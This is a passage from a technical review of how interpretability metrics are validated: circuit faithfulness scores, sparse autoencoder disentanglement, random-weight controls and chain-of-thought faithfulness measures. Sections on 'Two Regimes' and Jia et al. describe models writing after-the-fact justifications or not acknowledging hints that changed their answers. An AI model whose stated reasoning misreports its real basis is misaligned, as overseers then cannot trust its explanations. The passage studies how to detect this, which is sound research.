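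Geng and colleagues also tried two other faithfulness scores. One compares the model's output scores for right and wrong answers before they are turned into probabilities, and the other compares the probabilities. Counting each pair of circuits once per ablation method, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 5,809 of 151,605 comparisons on the ordinary tasks and 14,864 of 467,958 on InterpBench. That is only 3% to 4%, but in 9,229 of these errors the circuit ranked higher had agreement at least five points lower. All three scores are computed from the same runs of the ablated circuits, so they share any error the ablation introduces, and their agreeing on a ranking is weak evidence that it is correct.

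Misranking was more common among circuits found by automated search methods. With resampling, the KL score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs on the ordinary tasks, depending on the method, though the average losses were below two points. All three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 8.5% of these comparisons.

Geng and colleagues looked for a cause in 100 misrankings that appeared on both sets of prompts. They suspected that ablation changes the inputs that a circuit's own components receive, so the score partly depends on how well a circuit works on unusual inputs. They restored some of the model's normal activity outside both circuits and scored the circuits again. For 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a restoration that put the circuits in the right order on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough. The search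 allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so it also matters how often similar restorations reverse correct rankings.

Agreement with the model's answers is also an imperfect standard. On nine of the ten tasks, circuits found by the search method EAP-IG matched the InterpBench models' answers better on average than the known mechanism did, and on the tenth they matched equally well. If the builders' mechanism is the right answer, agreement ranks it too low. Geng and colleagues accept that their results show a failure to track behaviour, and that a circuit can reproduce a model's answers without being its mechanism.

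### Concepts planted in text

Another option is to use a real language model and control the text. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, wrote a grammar that generates sentences with four known properties: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present tense, positive and scientific. The grammar can also correlate two properties, such as science and positive sentiment, at any level from 0 to 1. They generated 382,884 sentences and trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

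The researchers know which concepts each sentence contains but not how the model stores them, so they checked that the concepts are separable. The probe for each concept did well on that concept and no better than chance on the others.

The SAEs looked well disentangled on measures that compare latents with labels. Most latents responded to only one concept, and a simple probe could recover every concept from the latents. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over many latents, and probes kept improving until they could use at least ten latents. The MCC that Mueller and colleagues report correlates a latent's activity with a label, whereas the one in *SynthSAEBench* compares directions. Two papers could therefore correctly report different MCCs for the same SAE.

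They then tested whether the latents could control the concepts separately. For each concept value, such as "science", they chose the latent that most influenced a probe for that value, set it to five times its normal maximum, and measured the effect with probes on the model's last layer. Selectivity is the change in the intended concept divided by the sum of the changes in values of the other concepts.

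When the planted concepts were almost uncorrelated, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 for all three SAE designs on both models. At 0.3, the unwanted changes add up to more than three times the intended one. But that total covers seven to nine of the eleven concept values, so a latent that affected every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. The latents are somewhat selective, though far less than the label-based measures suggest. A few scored above 1. Raising the correlation between concepts to 0.9 made little difference in most cases, so correlated training text isn't the main cause of the interference.

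Steering two latents together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. If steering one latent raises the score for "positive" by 2 and steering a latent for "science" raises it by 0.5, steering both raises it by about 2.5. Mueller and colleagues call such latents disjoint. The combined effect is predictable, but the science latent still changes the sentiment.

Here two families of disentanglement measures disagree about the same SAEs, most likely because they measure different properties. One tests whether a latent detects a single concept, and the other tests whether it controls a single concept. A researcher can rely on the first to monitor a model but needs the second to steer it. Part of the interference may come from the steering itself, which uses five times a latent's normal maximum, an extreme value that could disturb unrelated concepts.

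### Explanations with a known source

For written explanations, the right answer is the model's actual reason. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tried to set that reason by editing the model. Suppose they edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful only for the first copy, so a good metric should score it higher for that copy.

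They tested seven metrics in this way on four kinds of task, including counting objects and reasoning in several steps. Four of the metrics damage the written reasoning, in much the same ways as Resck and colleagues did. All seven often failed to beat random guessing. Metrics that give a continuous score did better than those that give a yes or no, but this may be partly because the formula, as printed, counts a tie as a failure. For example, a yes-or-no metric that gives both explanations the same verdict in 60% of pairs, and is right in three quarters of the rest, scores only 0.30.

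The planted reason is also less certain than a planted feature. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by putting the false fact in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves. A model might say no without using the false fact, in which case neither explanation is faithful and the test has no right answer.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, used a looser standard, a pair of models that they expected to differ. On science questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, according to a panel of four language models. They then checked whether metrics that don't look for hints would also rate Qwen3-8B as more faithful:

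| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | How uncertain another model is about the answer after reading only the reasoning | Right order |
| Grad-DE | Share of the answer's sensitivity that falls on the prompt | Right order |
| Grad-Nec | Share of the answer's sensitivity that falls on the reasoning | Right order |
| KL-Nec | How far the answer probabilities move when the model can't see its reasoning | Wrong order |

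The result for KL-Nec was statistically significant, so its error isn't noise. A related metric, KL-DE, measures the change when the model can't see the prompt. In a model trained to repair code, KL-DE depended strongly on how uncertain the model was about its answer, so it didn't cleanly track reliance on the prompt.

The evidence against KL-Nec is stronger than the evidence for the other three. With only two models, a metric that ranked them at random would get the order right half the time. Grad-DE and Grad-Nec are shares of the same total, so when one falls the other usually rises, and their agreement is little more evidence than one result. A longer chain of reasoning could also raise Grad-Nec just by containing more tokens. The standard is the rate at which models acknowledge hints, and Young found that this rate depends on the classifier.

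*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* adds a check against human labels. The metric that removes each reasoning step in turn gives a higher score the more the answer depends on the reasoning, and a higher score is meant to indicate faithfulness. Among traces with right answers, the scores ran the opposite way, averaging 0.230 for traces that people had labelled faithful and 0.405 for those labelled as after-the-fact justification. A likely reason is that a model that really solved the problem can work out a missing step again. The same reversal appeared in traces where the researchers knew from their own experiment that the answer depended on a hint, so the result doesn't rest only on the labellers' opinions.

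### Do planted answers resemble real ones?

All of these tests assume that a metric behaves on planted answers much as it would on real ones. *SynthSAEBench* represents every feature as a direction, but some concepts in a language model may not be represented that way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also had to guess how many features there are, how strongly they are correlated and how deep the hierarchy goes. They warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include.

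Their main evidence that the artificial model is realistic is that SAEs behave similarly on artificial and real activations. On both, for example, Matryoshka SAEs do well on probing despite poor reconstruction, and supervised probes outperform SAEs. This evidence is partly circular when the artificial model is used to judge SAEBench, because some of the patterns in real activations come from SAEBench scores. If those scores are biased, an artificial model that reproduces them isn't necessarily realistic.

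Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. SAEs are designed for activations made of sparse, linear directions, so a design that fails there is unlikely to succeed on messier activations. The argument is weaker for metrics, because Chanin had to translate SCR and TPP from professions into artificial features, and a failure could come from the translation. The case against SCR at large top-N is convincing because there is also a plausible mechanism for the failure, whereas TPP's odd results outside the dictionary could depend more on how this model was built.

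Artificial models can also make a metric look better than it is. For circuits found by automated search and tested with resampling, Geng and colleagues measured a misranking rate for faithfulness of 8.7% on InterpBench and 18.0% on the ordinary models. A researcher who had tested faithfulness only on InterpBench would have expected about half as many errors as occurred on the ordinary models. The gap isn't purely an effect of artificial models, because the tasks and circuits also differ.

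*Two Regimes* tested whether unfaithful written reasoning produced for an experiment resembles the kind that models produce on their own. The researchers created unfaithful traces either by instructing models to answer first and then write a justification, or by giving them hints that changed the answer without appearing in the reasoning. They trained probes on the activations behind each kind of trace and applied them to traces that people had labelled. Probes trained on the instructed traces, from seven models, did not detect the unfaithfulness that people had found. Probes trained on the hinted traces did, at least among wrong answers, though the result varied with the model and the source of the questions. A metric validated on instructed traces could therefore still miss the unfaithful reasoning that models produce on their own.

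## Scrambled, random and untrained models as controls

Nobody knows what score an SAE for a real language model should get, but researchers often know that one SAE should score worse than another. For example, an SAE with scrambled weights should score worse than the intact one. If a metric gives both the same score, a high score isn't evidence that an SAE has whatever the scrambling destroyed. This test is weaker than a comparison with a known answer, but it works on any language model. It can also be applied to autointerp and RAVEL, which Chanin could not run on artificial activations.

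*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Correcting for the number of comparisons would have removed that error. According to the paper, it is harder to deal with effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network. For instance, a probe accuracy of 0.74 is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing but means little if a probe on a network with random weights also reaches 0.74. The paper adds that researchers can randomise all or part of a network, or use a partly trained one, and that each comparison answers a different question.

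### A shuffled decoder and a random SAE

Chanin made two controls from a published SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 16,384 latents and about 125 active per token. In the scrambled version, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, so each latent still activates on the same text but is paired with another latent's direction. In the random version, Chanin replaced the weights with random numbers and set a threshold that kept about 125 latents active per token. The table gives averages over three runs. To save time, Chanin used fewer datasets and latents than usual, so the scores are comparable only with one another.

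| Score | Intact SAE | Scrambled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, top-10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp use only the encoder, so shuffling the decoder could not have changed their scores except through noise. These scores therefore provide no evidence about what a latent writes. A programming error that attached every decoder direction to the wrong latent would leave all three unchanged.

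SCR collapses because attribution depends on both when a latent is active and which direction it writes. In the intact SAE, a latent for female pronouns is more active on text about women and writes a direction that the gender probe uses. After the shuffle, that latent might write the direction for semicolons, while a latent that is equally active on text about men and women writes the pronoun direction. Few latents meet both conditions by chance, so ablating the top ten barely affects the probe.

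TPP should collapse for the same reason, but the evidence is less certain. Chanin describes the drop of 0.042 as well outside the noise, yet the intact SAE's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.029. With three runs per SAE, the drop is slightly below the smallest reliable gap of about 0.048. The SCR gap of 0.210 is nearly three times its own threshold.

RAVEL's score clearly collapses, but the collapse is harder to interpret because RAVEL doesn't add back the reconstruction error. A scrambled decoder therefore replaces the activation for "Paris" with an unrelated vector before the researcher has tried to change any fact. The scrambled SAE scored 0.29, so its isolation score was at most 0.58, which means it often damaged facts that should have stayed the same. RAVEL can detect a broken decoder, but an ordinary measure of reconstruction would detect it too.

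### The high floor of a random encoder

All six scores fall when the whole SAE is random, so Chanin counts this control as passed. But the random SAE still scores 0.744 on sparse probing. It beats guessing by 0.244, about two thirds of the intact SAE's margin of 0.358. Chanin warns that someone might mistake such an SAE for a weak but meaningful one.

Random latents do well partly because the language model has already separated many of the concepts, and partly because sparse probing picks the best latents from a large set. For example, if French and English texts differ along one direction in the model's activations, most random directions will be nearly perpendicular to it, but the closest of 16,384 is typically about four times as well aligned as an ordinary one. The probe then combines the five most useful latents. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a close match by chance,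 so a researcher needs a random baseline with the same number of latents.

Autointerp scores have less room to rise above their baseline. The random SAE scores 0.694, close to the 0.71 that a scorer can get by always answering "no", and the intact SAE is only 0.08 above that figure.

### Random parts inside a trained SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, report that SAEs with random components match fully trained ones on reconstruction, autointerp, sparse probing and RAVEL. This seems to contradict Chanin's results, but their baselines are only partly random:

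- **Frozen decoder.** The directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The encoder learns freely, but each decoder direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens. The table shows their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per token, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces.

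| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, k = 1 | Sparse probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. The soft-frozen SAE matches it on RAVEL and nearly does on autointerp (0.88 against 0.90), but scores well below it on sparse probing. The frozen-decoder SAE comes closest on sparse probing but does much worse on RAVEL. Sparse probing uses the encoder, which was trained even in the frozen-decoder SAE, so that probing score is not a purely random baseline.

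The frozen encoder is the closest equivalent of Chanin's random SAE on this metric. At k = 5 it scores 0.731 against 0.849 for the trained SAE, while Chanin found 0.744 against 0.858. The two studies used different dictionary sizes and datasets, so the near-identical numbers are partly luck, but the results clearly don't conflict. Chanin treats a gap of 0.114 as a clear failure of the random SAE, while Korznikov and colleagues call frozen encoders competitive despite a gap of 0.118. Both descriptions are defensible, because the gap is many times larger than the noise in the metric, but an SAE without a trained encoder still gets most of the trained SAE's score.

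The word "match" is too strong for many of the other comparisons. The trained SAE was significantly better than the frozen one in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing at k = 1 and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL, across three layers, two SAE designs and five kinds of frozen SAE. Each comparison used only three training seeds, so the tests could easily have missed real differences among the remaining 19. Korznikov and colleagues did not report significance tests for k = 5, where the gap for the frozen encoder is several times the variation between seeds.

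### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen SAE provides the most striking results, but its directions can still change considerably during training. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Every latent can therefore learn to output a substantial part of a real feature.

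Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a feature having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any random starting direction is practically zero. This rules out close matches to the feature but not partial ones, which may be enough to edit a fact. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31 to another direction. At that limit, the RAVEL score fell to 0.681 and explained variance fell to 0.691. The soft-frozen results are good evidence that a high RAVEL score doesn't require decoder directions that closely match the model's features. They are weaker evidence that random directions would do as well, and the fully frozen decoder's score of 0.554 suggests they wouldn't.

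RAVEL is also not a fair test at every layer. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, barely above the 0.5 that an SAE would get for perfect reconstruction with no edits. The frozen SAEs scored between 0.48 and 0.52. Because the trained SAEs hardly succeed at the task at these layers, the similar scores of the frozen ones are little evidence about the metric. These two layers account for 20 of the 30 RAVEL comparisons.

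Trained SAEs had significantly better explained variance than random ones in all 30 comparisons. But passing a control doesn't make a metric valid, and an SAE can explain much of the variance without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 equally common features. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the features, while a Top-K SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

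### A trained SAE on a random language model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead and trained ordinary SAEs on its activations. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In others they randomised everything except the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, or used the model as it was before training. As a noise control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

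Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE, mainly with fuzzing. In many settings, particularly in the larger models, trained and randomised models scored similarly, while the noise control scored near chance. Detection gave similar results. The gap between trained and randomised scores was wider in the smallest model, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found that autointerp distinguished trained from random one-layer models.

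The likely reason is that a random network still gives each token a fairly consistent representation, which an SAE can learn. In one randomised model, a latent's strongest activations were all on the word "small". A description of that latent can be accurate even though the model has learned nothing. The high score shows that the latent is easy to describe, but it isn't evidence that the latent reflects learned computation.

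Heap and colleagues found a difference that didn't show up in the average scores. They used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero when a latent is active on only one token. In trained models, it rose in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract concepts. In randomised models, it was usually lower and didn't rise in the same way. Entropy was also high for the noise control, so it isn't a measure of quality by itself. But only the trained model had many latents that were both spread over several tokens and easy to describe. Heap and colleagues claim only that average autointerp scores don't establish that SAEs capture what a trained model has learned, not that SAEs fail to capture it.

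### What each control randomises

The autointerp results seem to conflict until one compares which parts were random.

| Control | Language model | Encoder | Decoder | Autointerp result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin, scrambled decoder | Trained | Trained | Shuffled | Unchanged at 0.790 |
| Chanin, random SAE | Trained | Random | Random | Falls from 0.790 to 0.694 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, soft-frozen decoder | Trained | Trained | Limited to near its random start | 0.88 against 0.90 |
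| Korznikov and colleagues, frozen encoder | Trained | Random | Trained | Only about 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Heap and colleagues | Random | Trained | Trained | Often similar to a trained model |

The three studies agree, because autointerp scores fall when the encoder is random and stay high when it is trained, even if the decoder is wrong or the language model is untrained. The scores can therefore reveal an encoder that has learned nothing, but not the other two problems.

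The same rule doesn't fully explain the sparse probing results. The soft-frozen SAE has a trained encoder, yet at layer 12 it scored slightly lower at k = 5 than the SAE with a random encoder. On Llama-3-8B it scored higher, 0.848 against 0.798. Limiting the decoder may change what the encoder learns, but Korznikov and colleagues don't test this.

### Scores during training

An untrained SAE is another useful control, and researchers can extend it by scoring the same SAE at several points in training. If SAEs improve as they train, a good metric should rise. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SCR and TPP both rose on average, but Chanin found that they often fell.

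Karvonen and colleagues scored twelve SAEs for layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B at five points during 200 million tokens of training, by ablating up to 50 latents. Most of the improvement came early. After 20 million tokens, SCR had reached 85% of its final value on average, and TPP had reached 80% of its final value in Top-K SAEs. In ReLU SAEs, TPP took about 62 million tokens to reach 80%.

The one exception was an untrained ReLU SAE, which did relatively well on TPP when Karvonen and colleagues left out the language-model judge. It had about 9,000 active latents per token, nearly four times the number of dimensions in the activation, and they attribute its score to this density. Their explanation fits the high TPP scores they later found for trained SAEs with many active latents.

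Chanin trained four SAEs for layer 12 of the same model on 1.5 billion tokens each, saved 28 checkpoints of each, and fitted a straight line to each SAE's scores. The table gives the change in TPP per billion tokens.

| SAE | Top-10 | Top-20 | Top-50 | Top-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, 50 active | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
| BatchTopK, 100 active | +0.028 | +0.014 | −0.029 | −0.062 |
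| Matryoshka, 50 active | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.026 |
| Matryoshka, 100 active | +0.039 | +0.007 | −0.021 | −0.046 |

TPP rose with training in all four SAEs at top-10 but fell in all four at top-50 and above. Chanin's summary that TPP gets worse with training is too broad, because it doesn't hold at top-10, the setting Chanin treats as standard. SCR fell at top-10 in the two BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, but not in the two Matryoshka SAEs. At top-50 and above, it fell in all four. Reconstruction, sparse probing, sae-probes, autointerp and RAVEL disentanglement all rose.

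### Why the two training results can both be right

The studies mostly cover different stages of training. Karvonen and colleagues started from an untrained SAE and stopped at 200 million tokens. Chanin left out the untrained checkpoint and fitted the lines only to data from after the first 100 million tokens, when most of the early rise would have been over. A score could rise quickly at first and then decline slowly for the rest of training.

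The decline would also have been hard to see in the shorter runs. At Chanin's steepest rate for TPP at top-50, a score would fall by only about 0.009 between 20 million and 200 million tokens, compared with about 0.067 over the 1.4 billion tokens Chanin used to fit the lines. Training length may not be the whole explanation, because the layers, SAE designs and details of the metrics also differ. Scoring one set of SAEs at both layers, from the start of training to 1.5 billion tokens, would separate these causes.

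Chanin writes that the declines at top-500 imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The fitted lines don't support that claim, because they exclude the untrained SAE. They show that a partly trained SAE can score higher than the same SAE after much more training, which is a weaker objection to the metric.

### Does more training make a better SAE?

We can safely assume that a trained SAE is better than random weights, but less safely that an SAE is better after 1.5 billion tokens than after 100 million. Training reduces reconstruction error under a limit on the number of active latents, and an SAE can reconstruct better while separating concepts less well. Korznikov and colleagues found that one SAE's explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end. Later training could improve reconstruction slightly while splitting a general concept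 over many specific latents, in which case a lower disentanglement score would be correct.

A fall in TPP could also mean that the SAE has improved and the number of latents ablated no longer suits it. If training concentrates each concept in fewer latents, ablating the top ten removes more of the concept, so TPP rises. But a top-500 ablation would then include more latents that belong to other concepts, so it would damage the probes for those concepts and TPP would fall. This explanation fits the pattern in Chanin's table, although nobody has tested it. Plotting the damage to the intended probe and to the other probes separately would show whether it is right.

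In the artificial model, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores at large values of top-N, and the training results agree. Neither test is conclusive alone, but they rely on different assumptions, so together they make a fairly strong case against SCR at those settings.

TPP at top-500 is more puzzling, because it falls during training but correlates positively with the direction score in the artificial model. However, the two tests ablate different shares of the SAE. Ablating 500 latents removes 12% of the latents in the artificial model's SAEs, which have 4,096 each, but only 1.5% in the training experiment's SAEs, which have 32,768 each. In the artificial model's SAEs, 1.5% would be about 62 latents, which is between top-10, where TPP didn't track directions, and top-100, where it tracked them only moderately.

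The two tests also make different comparisons, since the artificial test ranks finished SAEs of different designs and sparsity levels, while the training test follows one SAE over time. TPP at top-500 could reflect differences between designs and still fall as each SAE trains. It also correlated negatively with the firing score, so it would tend to fall if later training mainly made latents fire more accurately rather than improving the directions they write. A researcher could test this directly by saving checkpoints of SAEs trained on the artificial model and checking whether TPP falls while their true scores rise.

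## Experiments that change one part of a metric

TPP may fall during training because the SAE gets worse or because ablating 500 latents no longer suits it. Scoring more checkpoints the same way won't show which is the cause. To find out, a researcher has to change one part of the metric, keep the SAEs and everything else fixed, and check whether the SAEs rank differently. Researchers have done this for the number of ablated latents and the size of the dictionary. They have also changed the mix of test examples, the probe, the data and the method of ablation, though some of these experiments changed more than one thing.

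### The share of positive examples

Most latents activate on a small share of text, so autointerp tests usually include far more activating passages than a random sample would. This choice can reverse the ranking of two descriptions. Suppose a scorer using description A recognises 90% of the passages that activate a latent (its sensitivity) and rejects 95% of those that don't (its specificity). With 1,000 passages of each kind, it makes 900 correct detections, 50 false alarms and 100 misses. F1 is 2 × 900 / (2 × 900 + 50 + 100), or about 0.92.

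Now suppose the latent is active on 1% of 100,000 passages. The scorer still detects 900 of the 1,000 activating passages, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,000, which is 4,950 false alarms. F1 falls to 1,800 / (1,800 + 4,950 + 100), or 0.26, although the description and the scorer have not changed. The table compares A with a narrower description, B.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1, half activating | F1, 1% activating | AUC |
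|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description A | 90% | 95% | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| Description B | 60% | 99.9% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

A is better on balanced examples, but B is much better when activating passages appear at the latent's real frequency. A has the higher AUC in both cases, because AUC doesn't depend on how common the activating passages are. Two researchers could therefore rank the same descriptions in opposite orders even with no noise in their measurements.

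Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 metrics penalise descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. They started with correct labels for which inputs contain a concept. In the missing labels test, they removed half of the positive labels at random, to imitate a description such as "black cat" for a neuron that is active on all cats. In the extra labels test, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding new ones to random inputs, to imitate a description such as "animals" for a neuron that is active only on dogs. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units, both in real vision and language models and in simulated units that matched a concept perfectly.

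The table gives the share of real units for which the score fell.

| Metric | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Correlation, half from the strongest activations | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |

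Recall, the share of activating inputs that the description covers, can't fall when a description becomes broader. The failures of most other metrics come from rare concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues varied how often simulated units were active. When a unit was active on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra labels test. As the unit became rarer, the changes in accuracy and AUC shrank towards zero. If a concept occurs in 0.05% of inputs, doubling its labels creates errors on another 0.05%, so accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995. The same doubling lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67, however rare the concept is.

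The two versions of correlation in the table differ in how Oikarinen and colleagues chose the inputs. Correlation passed with a uniform sample but failed when they took 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random, a method earlier studies had used for neurons and SAE latents. This comparison isolates the effect of biased sampling less well than the simulation does, because the biased sample was also very small. With only 25 random inputs, the sample would usually contain no examples of a rare extra label.

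The same change in sampling also mattered for units whose concept the researchers knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues measured how well each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0. Correlation reached 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with the biased sample. Precision fails the missing labels test but reached 0.80, almost the same as F1, which passes the test and reached 0.81. A metric can therefore fail a label test and still separate correct descriptions from incorrect ones about as well as one that passes. SAEBench's autointerp score also oversamples activating passages, so it may be too lenient towards broad descriptions, although the study did not test that score.

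### Probes that do the untangling themselves

A probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang used a control task to separate these two effects. The task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

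"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" compared each probe's accuracy on a linguistic task with its accuracy on a control task, where every word is assigned a random label. A probe is selective if it does much better on the linguistic task. On ELMo, an early language model, popular probes with a hidden layer did well on both tasks, so their high accuracy was weak evidence about what ELMo represented. The choice of score also reversed the ranking of two ELMo layers. Probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but they were much more selective on the second.

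A stronger probe can also hide entanglement. In an invented example, latent 1 mixes being a woman with being a nurse, and latent 2 mixes being a woman with being a professor.

| Biography | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Female professor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Male professor | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the four groups are equally common, a probe that uses one latent can identify gender with at most 75% accuracy, while a probe that uses both can add them and reach 100%. An SAE with a separate gender latent would score 100% with either probe, so only the one-latent probe distinguishes the two SAEs. Sparse probing is therefore a stricter test of separation at k = 1 than at k = 16. A probe with a hidden layer could even separate combinations that no weighted sum can.

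### Batch size and the number of probing tasks

SAEBench's documentation warns that SCR is sensitive to the batch size used for its probes. Chanin tested this on the artificial model, keeping top-N at 10, with 39 SAEs: the 35 trained ones, the perfect one, and three with random or shuffled weights.

| Batch size | SCR's correlation with directions | SCR's correlation with firing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.72 | +0.65 |
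| 16 (default) | +0.79 | +0.70 |
| 32 | +0.70 | +0.61 |
| 64 | +0.54 | +0.49 |

SCR tracked the true scores best at the default batch size and clearly worse at 64. This is probably because batch size affects how much the biased probe relies on the unwanted cue, as Karvonen and colleagues had seen on Gemma-2-2B. Chanin doesn't report what the probes learned at each batch size, so this explanation is a guess.

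The sweep also used only one random set of tasks. Over three sets, the correlation with directions at batch size 16 averaged +0.64, so the other two sets must have averaged about +0.57, close to the +0.54 in the table for a batch size of 64. The choice of tasks therefore matters about as much as the batch size, and a different batch size might work best on another set.

The change from sparse probing to sae-probes is harder to interpret, because it both introduced the cross-validated penalty and increased the number of datasets from five to 113. Sae-probes separates SAEs better. On Chanin's four SAEs with different designs, the spread between SAEs was 5.4 to 6.6 times the variation between checkpoints, depending on k. For sparse probing, it was 4.2 times at k = 1 and 2.8 times at k = 10.

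The effect on noise was less consistent. These are the standard deviations over five runs at k = 1:

| SAE | Sparse probing | sae-probes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 latents | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 latents | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.003 | 0.003 |

If noise fell only because the metric averaged over more datasets with independent errors, it should fall by a factor of at most √(113/5), or about 4.8. It fell about ninefold on the larger Gemma SAE and not at all on the Llama SAE. Five runs give only rough estimates, but the number of datasets alone doesn't explain this pattern well. Running the old datasets with cross-validation and the new ones without it would show how much each change contributed.

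### Planted features with different statistics

Chanin also kept the metrics fixed and changed the artificial data. In one variant, every feature was half as frequent; in another, every feature was 1.5 times as frequent; and in a third, the strengths of active features varied more. For each variant, Chanin trained five new SAEs and added three damaged ones and a perfect one. The table gives correlations with the direction score at top-10, using features in the dictionary.

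| Artificial model | SCR, trained SAEs only | SCR, all SAEs | TPP, all SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.65 | +0.64 | +0.18 |
| More varied strengths | +0.90 | +0.64 | +0.75 |
| Features half as frequent | +0.30 | +0.55 | +0.65 |
| Features 1.5 times as frequent | −0.10 | +0.13 | +0.77 |

With all the SAEs included, SCR was the better guide to directions in the standard model, but TPP was better in every variant. Support for SCR's ranking of Baker and Li's SAEs therefore depends on how closely a real language model resembles the standard artificial model.

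Chanin treats SCR's swing from +0.90 to −0.10 as a serious failure, too large for the random choice of tasks to explain. But with so few SAEs, a large swing could also arise by chance. If SCR had no relation to quality, the highest and lowest correlations across three panels of five SAEs would typically differ by about 0.85. The spread would be smaller if SCR tracked quality well, so the result is evidence against a strong, stable relationship, but it doesn't prove that feature statistics caused the change.

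Sparse probing at k = 16 varied just as widely among trained SAEs, from 0.00 with less frequent features to +1.00 with more frequent ones. Chanin doesn't count the 0.00 as a failure, because the direction score in that variant didn't rise or fall steadily with sparsity. The same explanation could apply to SCR's low score, and the paper doesn't rule it out.

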